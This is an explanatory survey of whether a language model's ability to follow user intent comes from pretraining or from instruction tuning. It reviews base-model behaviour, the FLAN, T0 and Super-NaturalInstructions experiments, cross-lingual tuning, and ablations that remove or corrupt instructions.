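# Does the ability to follow a user's intent come from pretraining or from instruction tuning?

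## Pretraining, instruction tuning and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and developers train one to be a chat assistant in stages. The first stage is pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. A base model often fails to answer a plain request, but after fairly brief instruction tuning it usually answers well, even when the tuning data contained no requests of that kind.

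Researchers explain the change in two ways. One explanation is that training on many varied instructions teaches the model to follow new ones. The other is that the base model already had the ability and tuning only brings it out. The answer affects practical choices, such as whether a developer with a strong base model should collect a thousand good examples or a million.

### From predicted text to answered requests

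Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, described the standard set-up. The probability of a text $x$ made of symbols $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the product of the probabilities of each symbol given those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

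Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to raise this product for text that people wrote. To generate text, a program feeds the model a prompt, draws a token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The procedure treats a request like any other string of words.

Suppose a base model is given the request "Write a short note asking my landlord to fix the boiler." On the web, this sentence could appear in a list of writing exercises, where the next line is likely to be another exercise, perhaps a letter to a bank. It could appear in a forum thread where each post quotes the last, so the sentence is repeated. Or it could head a page of sample letters, where a note does follow, but so do a second sample and a reader's comment, because web pages seldom stop after the part the user wants.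 A base model may produce any of these continuations, and each is a sound prediction.

Real base models behave much like this. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that base models repeat the question, invent extra questions, add background about the topic, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the base model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a prompt as if it were text on a random webpage.

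Newer base models still sometimes continue a prompt instead of answering it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, asked three of them for a creative solution to the troubles of an overworked student named Clara. Gemma-3-12B continued with marking rules, including partial credit for good ideas, as though the prompt were an exam paper. Endless output seems less common now. At most 4.32% of the base models' outputs on any type of task were still going after 4,000 tokens, though that count misses outputs that answer the prompt, start a second exercise and then stop. The base models also frequently returned nothing when a coding prompt ended with the mark that closes a block of code, presumably because that mark often ends the document in their training data.

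Instruction tuning trains a model to predict text, as pretraining does, but on different text. Each training example is an instruction $x$ followed by a good response $y$, and training raises $p(y \mid x)$, usually without training the model to predict the instruction itself. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, made these pairs by rewriting 62 existing research datasets as instructions. For example, labelled film reviews became questions about whether a review was positive. Other teams pay people to write good responses to the kinds of requests users make.

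Preference training usually comes next, and it draws on judgments about responses instead of finished examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. They first tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations, drawing on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to score responses as the contractors would. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ its loss is

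$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model puts the pair in the human order. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from the probabilities of the model tuned on demonstrations. That penalty has some bearing on the dispute. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning under a tight constraint of this kind may only amplify behaviour that the base model could already produce.

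Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the real case, so that the most natural continuation is another correct example. Zero-shot prompting describes the task without giving examples, and GPT-3 was much worse at it. Wei and colleagues cite reading comprehension and question answering, and suggest that an instruction without examples may not look enough like pretraining text. A fixed set of examples can also put a base model into a general answering mode, whatever the next request is, which is called in-context alignment. Two InstructGPT researchers competed to find such a prefix for GPT-3, spending an hour each, and kept the one that got the highest score from the reward model.

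### Four abilities under one name

A model needs several things to write the boiler note correctly, and studies of "instruction following" often measure them together.

The model needs the knowledge and skill to do the task. It must write grammatical English, connect boilers with heating and landlords with repairs, and know roughly how a polite letter goes. Hardly anyone doubts that pretraining supplies all of this for such an ordinary task.

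Following a user's intent also requires matching the request to the right kind of response. "Write this note", "shorten this note" and "is this note polite?" can accompany the same text but call for different outputs. A model could be good at both summary and translation and still do the wrong one. Radford and colleagues express this formally by saying that a system built for one task estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, while a general system has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. For a language model, the task is also text in the prompt.

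Following a user's intent also requires a disposition to respond at all. Instead of replying, GPT-3 wrote four more requests that closely followed the pattern of the original, down to the six-year-old, so the wording of the request plainly shaped the output. The output doesn't show whether GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing. Lin and colleagues observed that an untuned model could give a fluent answer once the text already began "Thank you for asking! The", which suggests that in such cases the model lacks little besides the disposition to answer. Tuning can also make models too inclined to respond. When Cheng and colleagues gave tuned models an unfinished sentence to complete, the models sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted.

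Finally, following intent in the full sense includes inferring what the request leaves unsaid. The tenant presumably wants a note that is fit to send today and has no invented dates, and perhaps a firmer one if the heating has been off for a week. Ouyang and colleagues held that a model should act on both explicit and implicit intentions. They told their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt had meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They also conceded that the contractors had not written most of these prompts and might have misread them. Much of the research on "instruction following" never tests this inference, because its test questions state every requirement.

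A model can have one of the four without the others, and much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the rest. If a simple trick gets a base model to reply, that shows the disposition was easy to supply. It is weak evidence about the mapping for unusual requests, and weaker still about unstated wishes.

### The two positions

Both positions trace back to the GPT-2 paper. Radford and colleagues noted that a task can be written as a sequence, for example "translate to french", then an English text, then the French one. Supervised training on such sequences uses the ordinary text-prediction objective, but scores only the output part. So a model that predicted every symbol as well as possible would also predict the outputs as well as possible, even if nobody marked which symbols were outputs. This argument applies at the optimum, and real training may fall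 far short of it. In a toy version, they found that large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. For the open web, they offered only a "speculation" that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary text, which would amount to unsupervised multitask learning. GPT-2 gave this some support by matching or beating three of four baseline systems on a test of questions about a passage, without using the 127,000 or more training examples available.

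Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, started from the idea that if prediction teaches tasks implicitly, explicit training on many tasks might teach them better. They also doubted how implicit the earlier learning had been, since whole websites consist of trivia questions with their answers. Wei and colleagues expected that a model that learns to perform tasks described by instructions would learn to follow instructions, even for tasks it had never seen. The two teams tuned large pretrained models to produce T0 and FLAN, and tested them on held-out tasks, meaning kinds of task kept out of the tuning data. On this multitask view, pretraining is still necessary, but variety in tuning produces a general ability that the base model lacked or had only in a weak and unreliable form.

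Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rival position the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, for which they tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, by which they mean the later tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text comes in many formats, such as exam papers, forum threads and encyclopedia entries, and on this view tuning selects the one in which a helpful party answers a question. They inferred that if tuning is largely about style, one can tune a pretrained model sufficiently "with a rather small set of examples".

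OpenAI had expressed a similar view a year earlier in its announcement of InstructGPT, suggesting that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. Its reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That figure limits how much new knowledge the tuning could have added. It is weaker evidence that the tuning didn't teach the model to map requests to responses, which may take very little data to learn once the model has the knowledge. Lin and colleagues went further than Zhou's team and asked whether a base model needs any tuning at all.

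The hypothesis is less precise than it looks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition, and they propose a formal restatement in terms of program length. Because the terms are vague, quite different findings have been counted as support: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few of the model's weights is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. Critics have also used the vagueness. Some take the hypothesis to imply that performance should reach its ceiling after very little tuning, and reject it as incomplete because many tasks need far more tuning than that. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as supported by behaviour and by comparisons of models' internal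 representations, but qualified by gains that continue to grow with more tuning data.

The corollary also holds in only one direction. If tuning teaches only format, a small set of examples should be enough. But a small set might also be enough because a well-pretrained model learns new things quickly, including the mapping. The hypothesis predicts LIMA-style results, but those results don't rule out the other explanation.

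The disagreement can be stated more precisely as whether post-training elicits abilities or creates them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* distinguishes mainly raising the likelihood of behaviour already within the model's reach from widening what the model can reach. The training method alone does not show which has happened, since good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. The answer may also differ among the four abilities. For example, tuning could elicit knowledge but create a habit of asking about missing details.

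### What each position predicts

The forecasts below follow from the two claims if we take each in close to its strongest form, though neither side presented its forecasts this way.

| Test | If varied tuning builds the ability | If tuning selects a format |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tuning examples | Unfamiliar requests suffer once whole kinds of task drop out of the data | Little changes until the set is very small |
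| More tuning tasks | Performance on held-out tasks keeps rising | Gains level off early, once the format is settled |
| No tuning | The base model handles new requests poorly, even with a good prompt | A prompt that shows the format brings the base model close to the tuned one |

The result of each test can be explained in more than one way. Zhou and colleagues chose their thousand examples for diverse prompts and a uniform style of response, and a set that size can cover a great many kinds of request. Their good result is evidence that tuning doesn't need many examples, but variety may still matter. If performance on held-out tasks rises as tuning tasks are added, tuning might be building a general ability, or some of the added tasks might exercise skills that the held-out ones need. Defenders of the hypothesis can also accept some gain from tuning, because the hypothesis includes the word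 "almost". When an untuned model is given a prompt with worked examples, those examples are a small training set of another kind, and somebody had to search for a prompt that worked. If the prompt fails, a better one might exist.

The outcome also depends on what the experimenters measure. Accuracy on held-out tasks is the share of questions a model answers correctly on kinds of task absent from the tuning data. For multiple-choice questions, Sanh and colleagues had the model score each given answer and took the most likely one. The model never had to begin or end a reply, so disposition hardly affected the result. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or model judge prefers one model's response to another's. It reflects all four abilities, along with tone and length. The largest InstructGPT won against untuned GPT-3 about 85% of the time. A checkable instruction is one whose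 completion a program can verify, such as a word limit. IFEval is a benchmark made up of such instructions. The program checks only the stated requirement, so a boiler note of under fifty words passes a word-limit check even if it is addressed to the wrong person.

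## Experiments that train on many tasks and test on unseen ones

In 2021 and 2022 several teams tested the multitask view by tuning base models on dozens, then hundreds, then more than a thousand research tasks and evaluating the models on held-out tasks. These experiments still matter because they compared the same model before and after tuning and varied the number of tasks, examples and wordings separately. The models themselves are now obsolete, and beating GPT-3 no longer means much.

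### How the test works

Wei and colleagues applied this procedure most strictly in their work on FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. In the natural language inference cluster, for example, a template might give two sentences and ask whether the first implies the second. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, so some templates for film reviews asked the model to write a review.

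The team then took LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights), tuned it on every cluster except one, and tested it on the cluster left out. To test another cluster, they started again from the base model. FLAN is therefore a set of models, each tuned without a different cluster.

Some earlier work called a test unseen if the training data lacked that particular dataset, so a model could train on one set of film reviews and be tested on another. Wei and colleagues removed every dataset of the same type. When they tested natural language inference, they also removed paraphrase detection, which they considered too similar. Deciding which tasks are too similar takes judgement. Sanh and colleagues, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, kept paraphrase data in T0's training set when they tested inference. They argued that the tasks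 differ because paraphrase requires implication in both directions rather than one, and cited a finding that training on paraphrases can make a model worse at inference.

In these experiments, "unseen" means only that a task was absent from the tuning data. The pretraining text may have contained many similar tasks. The experiments can therefore show that tuning on some tasks improves performance on others, but a good score isn't enough to determine whether the model learned to do the new task during pretraining or tuning.

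### Gains over the untuned model

FLAN's best-known result is that it beat the larger, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 had different pretraining data, though, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT is better evidence about the effect of tuning. The table gives four of the scores Wei and colleagues reported. Translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

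| Test | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, five or ten examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Inference questions (ANLI, first round) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

For translation, trivia and sentiment, tuning on other kinds of task helped almost exactly as much as putting a handful of examples in the prompt. The base model, LaMDA-PT, could evidently do all three already, and FLAN just no longer needed the examples. This is what we would expect if tuning selects a format. But on ANLI, an inference test, tuning helped and examples didn't. The same holds to a lesser degree for SQuAD, a test of questions about a passage, where the base model with examples scored 50.2 and FLAN without them scored 79.5. Tuning didn't beat examples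 on every inference test, though. On SNLI, FLAN scored 43.0 and the base model with examples scored 54.7.

FLAN also gained little on tests that resembled pretraining text. It beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun reference, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the instruction being largely redundant when the task is to continue a text. This fits the idea that tuning mostly helps the model handle requests whose format differs from that of pretraining text.

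In another experiment in the same paper, which tests elicitation more directly, Wei and colleagues trained a prompt instead of writing one. The prompt was ten vectors of numbers placed before the input, and training adjusted them while the model's own weights stayed fixed. If LaMDA-PT lacked only a good prompt, a trained one should bring it level with FLAN. With 32 training examples for each of eight language tests, LaMDA-PT averaged about 64 and FLAN about 78. With the full training sets, they averaged 79 and 87. Ten vectors can store little new skill, so LaMDA-PT must already have had much of the skill these tests require. But FLAN still led with the full training sets, and with only 32 examples per test it scored about as high as LaMDA-PT did with the full sets.

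T0 seems to be stronger evidence for the multitask view. Sanh and colleagues tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and tested that single model on four kinds of task, all held out of the tuning: inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and telling apart the senses of a word. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 was about sixteen times as large. The gains over the untuned T5 were larger, with median accuracy across prompts rising from 52% to 81% on RTE, an inference test where guessing gives 50%, and from 49% to 95% on choosing the right ending for a short story.

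The test only compared the probabilities that the untuned T5 assigned to the given answers, so the model could not have failed simply by not replying. Either it could not match these prompts to the right task or it could not do the task. But T5 was a weak starting point. Its pretraining mostly involved filling in gaps in text, with a shorter stage of next-word prediction added later. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, in the format OpenAI had used for GPT-3, T5 got 10.7% right. A GPT-3 model of similar size got 72.5%, though Sanh and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had trained on much of that test. T0's large gains may come partly from learning to respond to prompts at all, which GPT-3 could already do to some extent.

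### More tasks, more examples, larger models

Wei and colleagues grouped datasets into clusters by type of task. They tuned a model on one to seven clusters and tested it on three others: natural language inference, trivia-style questions and commonsense reasoning. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. If tuning only settled the format, a few tasks should have been enough. With the number of clusters fixed at seven, using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised performance by almost 10%. The researchers added the clusters in a single order, largest first, so the experiment doesn't show which kinds of task helped most.

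T0 improved less consistently as training datasets were added. Sanh and colleagues raised the number of datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and reported that the median score rose at both steps on all five datasets that remained held out. But in their full table of results, the RTE score fell from 81% to 65% and then rose to 85%.

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered a much larger collection of tasks, which made smoother curves possible. It had 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task had a written definition, averaging 57 words, and usually a few worked examples. The researchers trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others from categories kept out of training. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

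Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, against 52.1 for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, 45.0 for untuned GPT-3 and 30.2 for untuned T5. A T5 trained directly on the test tasks still did much better, at 74.3. The prompts contained a task definition and two worked examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is also weak evidence about chat, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT mainly for its users' requests and these were research tasks with mostly short answers.

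The curves are more informative than the ranking. Yizhong Wang and colleagues varied three quantities:

- With more training tasks, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number, up to all 757.
- With more examples per task, the score stopped improving at 64.
- With larger models, the score again rose with the logarithm of size. The T5-Large model tuned on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model tuned on 128 tasks (48.4).

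Both sides can cite these curves. Sixty-four examples are few for learning a difficult skill from scratch, so the early plateau suggests that the model was mostly learning to recognise and carry out tasks it already had the ability to do. But adding more tasks kept helping, which suggests that it was learning more than a single answer format. A logarithmic curve also explains how one team can report steady gains while another reports that they flatten. If the score is $a + b \log n$ for $n$ tasks, going from 400 tasks to 800 helps as much as going from 4 to 8, and each additional task helps less than the one before.

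In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues extended the test to more tasks. They tuned T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of the Flan 2022 collection, ranging from 8 tasks to all 1,836. Chung and colleagues had introduced that collection in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). On eight tasks included in every subset, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, though larger models peaked later and lost less. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects that was not in the collection, scores kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tasks for all but the smallest model, which peaked before the full collection. So the number of tasks at which gains level off depends on whether the test is already in the training mixture.

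However, MMLU is a less strict test of performance on unseen tasks than FLAN's held-out clusters. The training collection excluded MMLU but included many other question-answering datasets, some of them multiple-choice, so a rising score may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

The number of tasks is also a poor measure of variety. Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from a mixture that weighted all sources equally. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 1,550 of the tasks, but removing it lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing the far smaller set of tasks that came from T0's collection and were not already in FLAN's lowered it to 44.7. They warned against expecting much from more than 1,800 tasks without attention to diversity and quality. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) similarly calls it a "plausible speculation" that a certain number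 of representative tasks is enough and that more may add nothing.

The pattern partly holds for agents, models that act in many steps, for example by operating a website. In *AgentBank* (2024), training on more distinct tasks improved performance on held-out ones even when the researchers kept the range of skills the same. More recorded runs also helped. A model trained on 1,000 runs generalized markedly worse than one trained on over 50,000, though the gains were levelling off by then. Sixty-four examples per task may be enough for a model to learn how to interpret a short question, but not to learn long sequences of actions.

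### Two conflicts between FLAN and T0

The two best-known experiments gave different results on whether training with several wordings of the same task helps. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset to keep the model from depending on one phrasing. When they compared one, four and ten templates, the number hardly mattered with one dataset per cluster and made no difference with four. They suggested that models this large don't easily overfit to a single task. Sanh and colleagues compared averages of 0, 1, 5.7 and 8.03 prompts per dataset, where 0 means the untuned T5. Training with one prompt per dataset raised held-out performance substantially but didn't consistently narrow the spread between good and bad test prompts. Going from 1 to 5.7 raised the median on 8 of 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on 7. Going from 5.7 to 8.03 raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on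 8.

Sanh and colleagues' explanation is that their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. They invited other researchers to contribute, and 36 people at 24 institutions wrote prompts in whatever style they liked. In one prompt, the administrator of a question-and-answer website asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. Most of FLAN's instructions were a short sentence. The explanation is reasonable, but Sanh and colleagues left a full investigation to later work.

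T0 and FLAN disagree less than they seem to about whether varied wording helps. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the medians in T0's full results are about 43% with no training prompts, 57% with one per dataset, 60% with an average of 5.7 and 63% with an average of 8.03. Nearly three quarters of the gain came with the first prompt. The last step also added reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit a given answer, so it increased the variety of tasks as well as of wordings. Reversed tasks can matter a great deal for unseen tests. When Longpre and colleagues removed them from Flan 2022, a 3-billion-parameter model's zero-shot MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while its score on familiar tasks did not change. Rewording alone therefore accounts for under three points of accuracy in T0, plus somewhat steadier results across prompts. FLAN's test could easily have missed an effect of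 that size.

The other disagreement is about small models. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the roughly forty training tasks might use up a small model's capacity and leave none for new ones. Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters. As possible reasons, they again pointed to their more varied prompts, and also to T5's pretraining on gap-filling, which other work had found to be a better basis for further training.

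Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, tested how the form of pretraining affects the results of tuning. They pretrained six models with different designs and objectives on the same amount of text, then tuned them on T0's data. Before tuning, the best zero-shot model was a GPT-style next-word predictor. After tuning, the order reversed, and models pretrained to fill gaps in text did best. The form of pretraining affects how much a model gains from the same tuning, and its zero-shot score before tuning is a poor guide to that gain.

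Gap-filling can't be the whole explanation, though. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) reports held-out gains from tuning BLOOM, a family of next-word predictors like LaMDA-PT, even at 560 million parameters. Low starting scores probably contributed. Untuned BLOOM scored near chance on the paper's tests, as untuned T5 did on most of T0's, which left little room to get worse. FLAN's average included commonsense completion, where a next-word predictor can start well above chance and where tuning brought little benefit even at 137 billion parameters. T0's gains were also uneven at 3 billion parameters, where the tuned model stayed at or close to chance on six of the eleven datasets, including all three rounds of ANLI.

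FLAN's threshold therefore seems specific to one family of models and one set of tests. The more general finding is that larger models gain more from tuning. Sutawika and colleagues found that the gap between tuned and untuned BLOOM widened as the models grew. This could be because tuning draws on abilities that larger models have more of, or because larger models are better learners.

### New tasks in a different style

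These experiments test models on new tasks but usually keep the style of prompt used in training, and changing that style can undo much of the benefit of instruction tuning. Yizhong Wang and colleagues tested T0 on prompts with long definitions and labelled examples, and it scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of the untuned T5. They suspected that the prompts in T0's training were too different in style. Conversely, Sutawika and colleagues tested a multilingual version of Tk-Instruct on conversational prompts, and it did much worse than their own model of the same size. They blamed its training on prompts with fixed fields for the definition, input and output.

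A controlled test in Super-NaturalInstructions shows the same weakness. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with two worked examples per prompt, and no definitions, scored 49.3 when given examples at test time. Given only a definition, it scored 22.4, below the 28.5 obtained by copying the output of a random example. A model trained on definitions alone scored 45.0 when given only a definition. The first model had seen the same tasks but had not learned to act on a definition. Models trained on prompts containing both definitions and examples handled most variations well.

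These failures are evidence against a broad reading of the held-out results. If tuning had taught T0 a general ability to do what a text asks, T0 should not have failed when given a longer and more explicit description. The failures are also evidence against the idea that tuning merely switches on an ability to follow any instruction. The models learned something tied to a particular way of presenting tasks.

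Later collections mixed the styles. Flan 2022 combined the data of FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, keeping their varied tasks and wordings as well as the reversed tasks. It used training prompts both with and without worked examples, and added answers that spell out their reasoning. Longpre and colleagues found that making only 5% of the training prompts few-shot could noticeably improve zero-shot performance. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the combined collection scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU, compared with 41.4 when trained on FLAN's data and 35.6 when trained on Super-NaturalInstructions. *OPT-IML* (2022) merged eight earlier collections and refined the held-out design by measuring three levels of generalization instead of one.

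Tuning data also shape a model's answers in unintended ways. Most of the tasks that Sutawika and colleagues used had answers of a sentence or less, and their tuned model wrote programs with 70% fewer characters than BLOOM did. Setting a minimum answer length raised its score on a translation task by 9 points, so tuning had hidden some of the model's ability to translate.

### Tuning in English and testing in other languages

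Sutawika and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the contributions of pretraining and instruction tuning. They took BLOOM, which was pretrained on text in 46 human languages, and tuned one version on T0's English data alone. They then tested it on held-out tasks in other languages, with the instructions still in English. The tuned model also improved on these tasks, scoring over 50% higher than untuned BLOOM on sentence completion across several languages. English tuning can't have taught the model the vocabulary or grammar of the other languages, so the model must have learned those in pretraining, and tuning added something that worked across languages.

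Sutawika and colleagues conjecture that their models learn "higher-level capabilities" that aren't tied to a particular task or language. If so, tuning produced these capabilities, as the multitask view holds. But the results would look the same if BLOOM could already do these tasks in each language and English tuning made it apply that ability to the input, so good performance on a task or language absent from the tuning data doesn't show that tuning taught it.

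Adding tuning data in the other languages improved the results further. The resulting models, BLOOMZ and its T5-style counterpart mT0, even improved at natural language inference in languages that the team had not meant to include in training. The team found traces of these languages in BLOOM's corpus. Thai made up about 0.006% of the text they examined, which would amount to some 20 million tokens in the whole corpus. BLOOMZ did best in the languages that were most common in pretraining, but the tuning data had nearly the same mix of languages, which weakens the evidence that pretraining was responsible.

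The ability to follow instructions transferred less well across languages. BLOOMZ was trained on data in many languages, but with English instructions. On a multilingual inference test, its accuracy was about 53% with English instructions and about 41% with instructions human translators had put into the language of the test. Tuning on machine-translated instructions raised the second figure to about 46%. Understanding a request in a given language is therefore a different ability from doing the task in that language, and it improved with direct training.

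The clearest sign of dependence on pretraining comes from programming. BLOOM, which was pretrained on code, solved 15.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, on the first try. BLOOMZ, the version of BLOOM with multitask tuning, solved 12.1%, so the tuning did not help even though its data included code. mT0 was tuned on the same data, but its base model was not pretrained on code, and it solved none of the problems.

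## Experiments that remove or corrupt the instructions

Models tuned on many tasks improve on tasks left out of the tuning. They may have learned to read instructions, but they may instead have learned what answers usually look like, or become better at guessing the task from the rest of the prompt. To test whether the instructions matter, researchers remove or corrupt them and measure how much performance drops. If a model does as well with an empty, irrelevant or misleading instruction as with a proper one, its gains must have come from something other than reading the instructions.

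Corrupting the instructions in the training data tests whether tuning depends on them. Corrupting only the test prompt shows whether the finished model uses the instructions, but it may have learned to do so in pretraining.

### Tuning without instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came from training on many tasks, with the instructions adding nothing. They tuned LaMDA-PT in two other ways. One version was trained on inputs and outputs alone, such as an English sentence and its French translation, with no request to translate. The other was trained with a label naming the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on four held-out task clusters.

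The version tuned without templates was at a disadvantage because it was tested with FLAN's instructions, which it needed to identify the task, but had never seen such prompts in tuning. The comparison with the version tuned on dataset names is fairer, because Wei and colleagues also tested that version with dataset names, and it still performed worse than FLAN. Even so, a name like "WMT'14" reveals little about an unfamiliar task. The ablation shows that sentences describing tasks are better training data than bare labels, but not which part of the sentence helps.

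The advantage of tuning with instructions shrinks to a few points when the model can also train on the new tasks. In *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023) tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, with and without instructions, then trained each version on up to 200 examples of each held-out task. When they trained a separate model for each new task, the version with instructions scored 68.3 on ROUGE-L and the version without them scored 64.3. Even this gap may overstate the benefit of the earlier tuning, because the better version also kept its instructions during the later training.

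*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) and *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) later tuned models on responses alone, to test how well they could follow instructions without training on any.

### What tuning takes from an instruction

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions with shortened task definitions. For classification tasks, they kept only the permitted answers, for example "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested this way scored almost the same as models given full definitions, whether they had 10 or 800 training examples per task.

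A separate experiment kept the definitions and replaced the worked example in each training prompt with one that had the right form but a wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the model trained on correct examples did slightly better.

A baseline that picks at random from the permitted outputs gets 42.6% of the classification questions right. The tuned model got 43% after training on one example per task, up from about 13% for the untuned T5. The share of its answers that were on the permitted list rose from 27% to 97%. So the early gain was no more than a model could get by learning the form of the answer and guessing. Accuracy reached 52% with 200 examples per task, so tuning on more examples did improve on guessing.

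Kung and Peng suggest that the gains of instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns such as the output format. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because the models without definitions still had two correct worked examples, and the models with a misleading example still had the definition. Either could be enough to identify the task. Misleading examples in the test prompts also lowered scores, whichever kind of example a model had trained on, which shows that the models did use the examples. The drop was mostly on word analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?".

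Format also explains part of T0's poor result on Super-NaturalInstructions, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues had attributed to unfamiliar prompts. T0's classification accuracy was 34% when it answered freely and 51% when Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted answers. A small Tk-Instruct model, trained on ten examples per task, got 47% under the same restriction.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (*Did You Read the Instructions?*, 2023) used the same dataset but removed particular kinds of sentence from the definitions and retrained the models after each removal. They left two worked examples in every prompt. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on held-out tasks.

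| Definition in the prompt | BART-Large (400 million parameters) | T5-Large (770 million) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Full, minus information about labels | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Full, with the words shuffled | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Only the task's category, domain, reasoning type and labels | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

These results agree with Kung and Peng's about labels, because the rest of the definition did not help without the label information. A short form listing the labels and a few facts about the task did nearly as well as the full text. But the full definition helped the largest model far more, raising T5-XL's score by 9.4 points, compared with 4.0 for T5-Large and 1.5 for BART-Large. Removing secondary details lowered T5-XL's score by about 1.5 points and did not hurt T5-Large.

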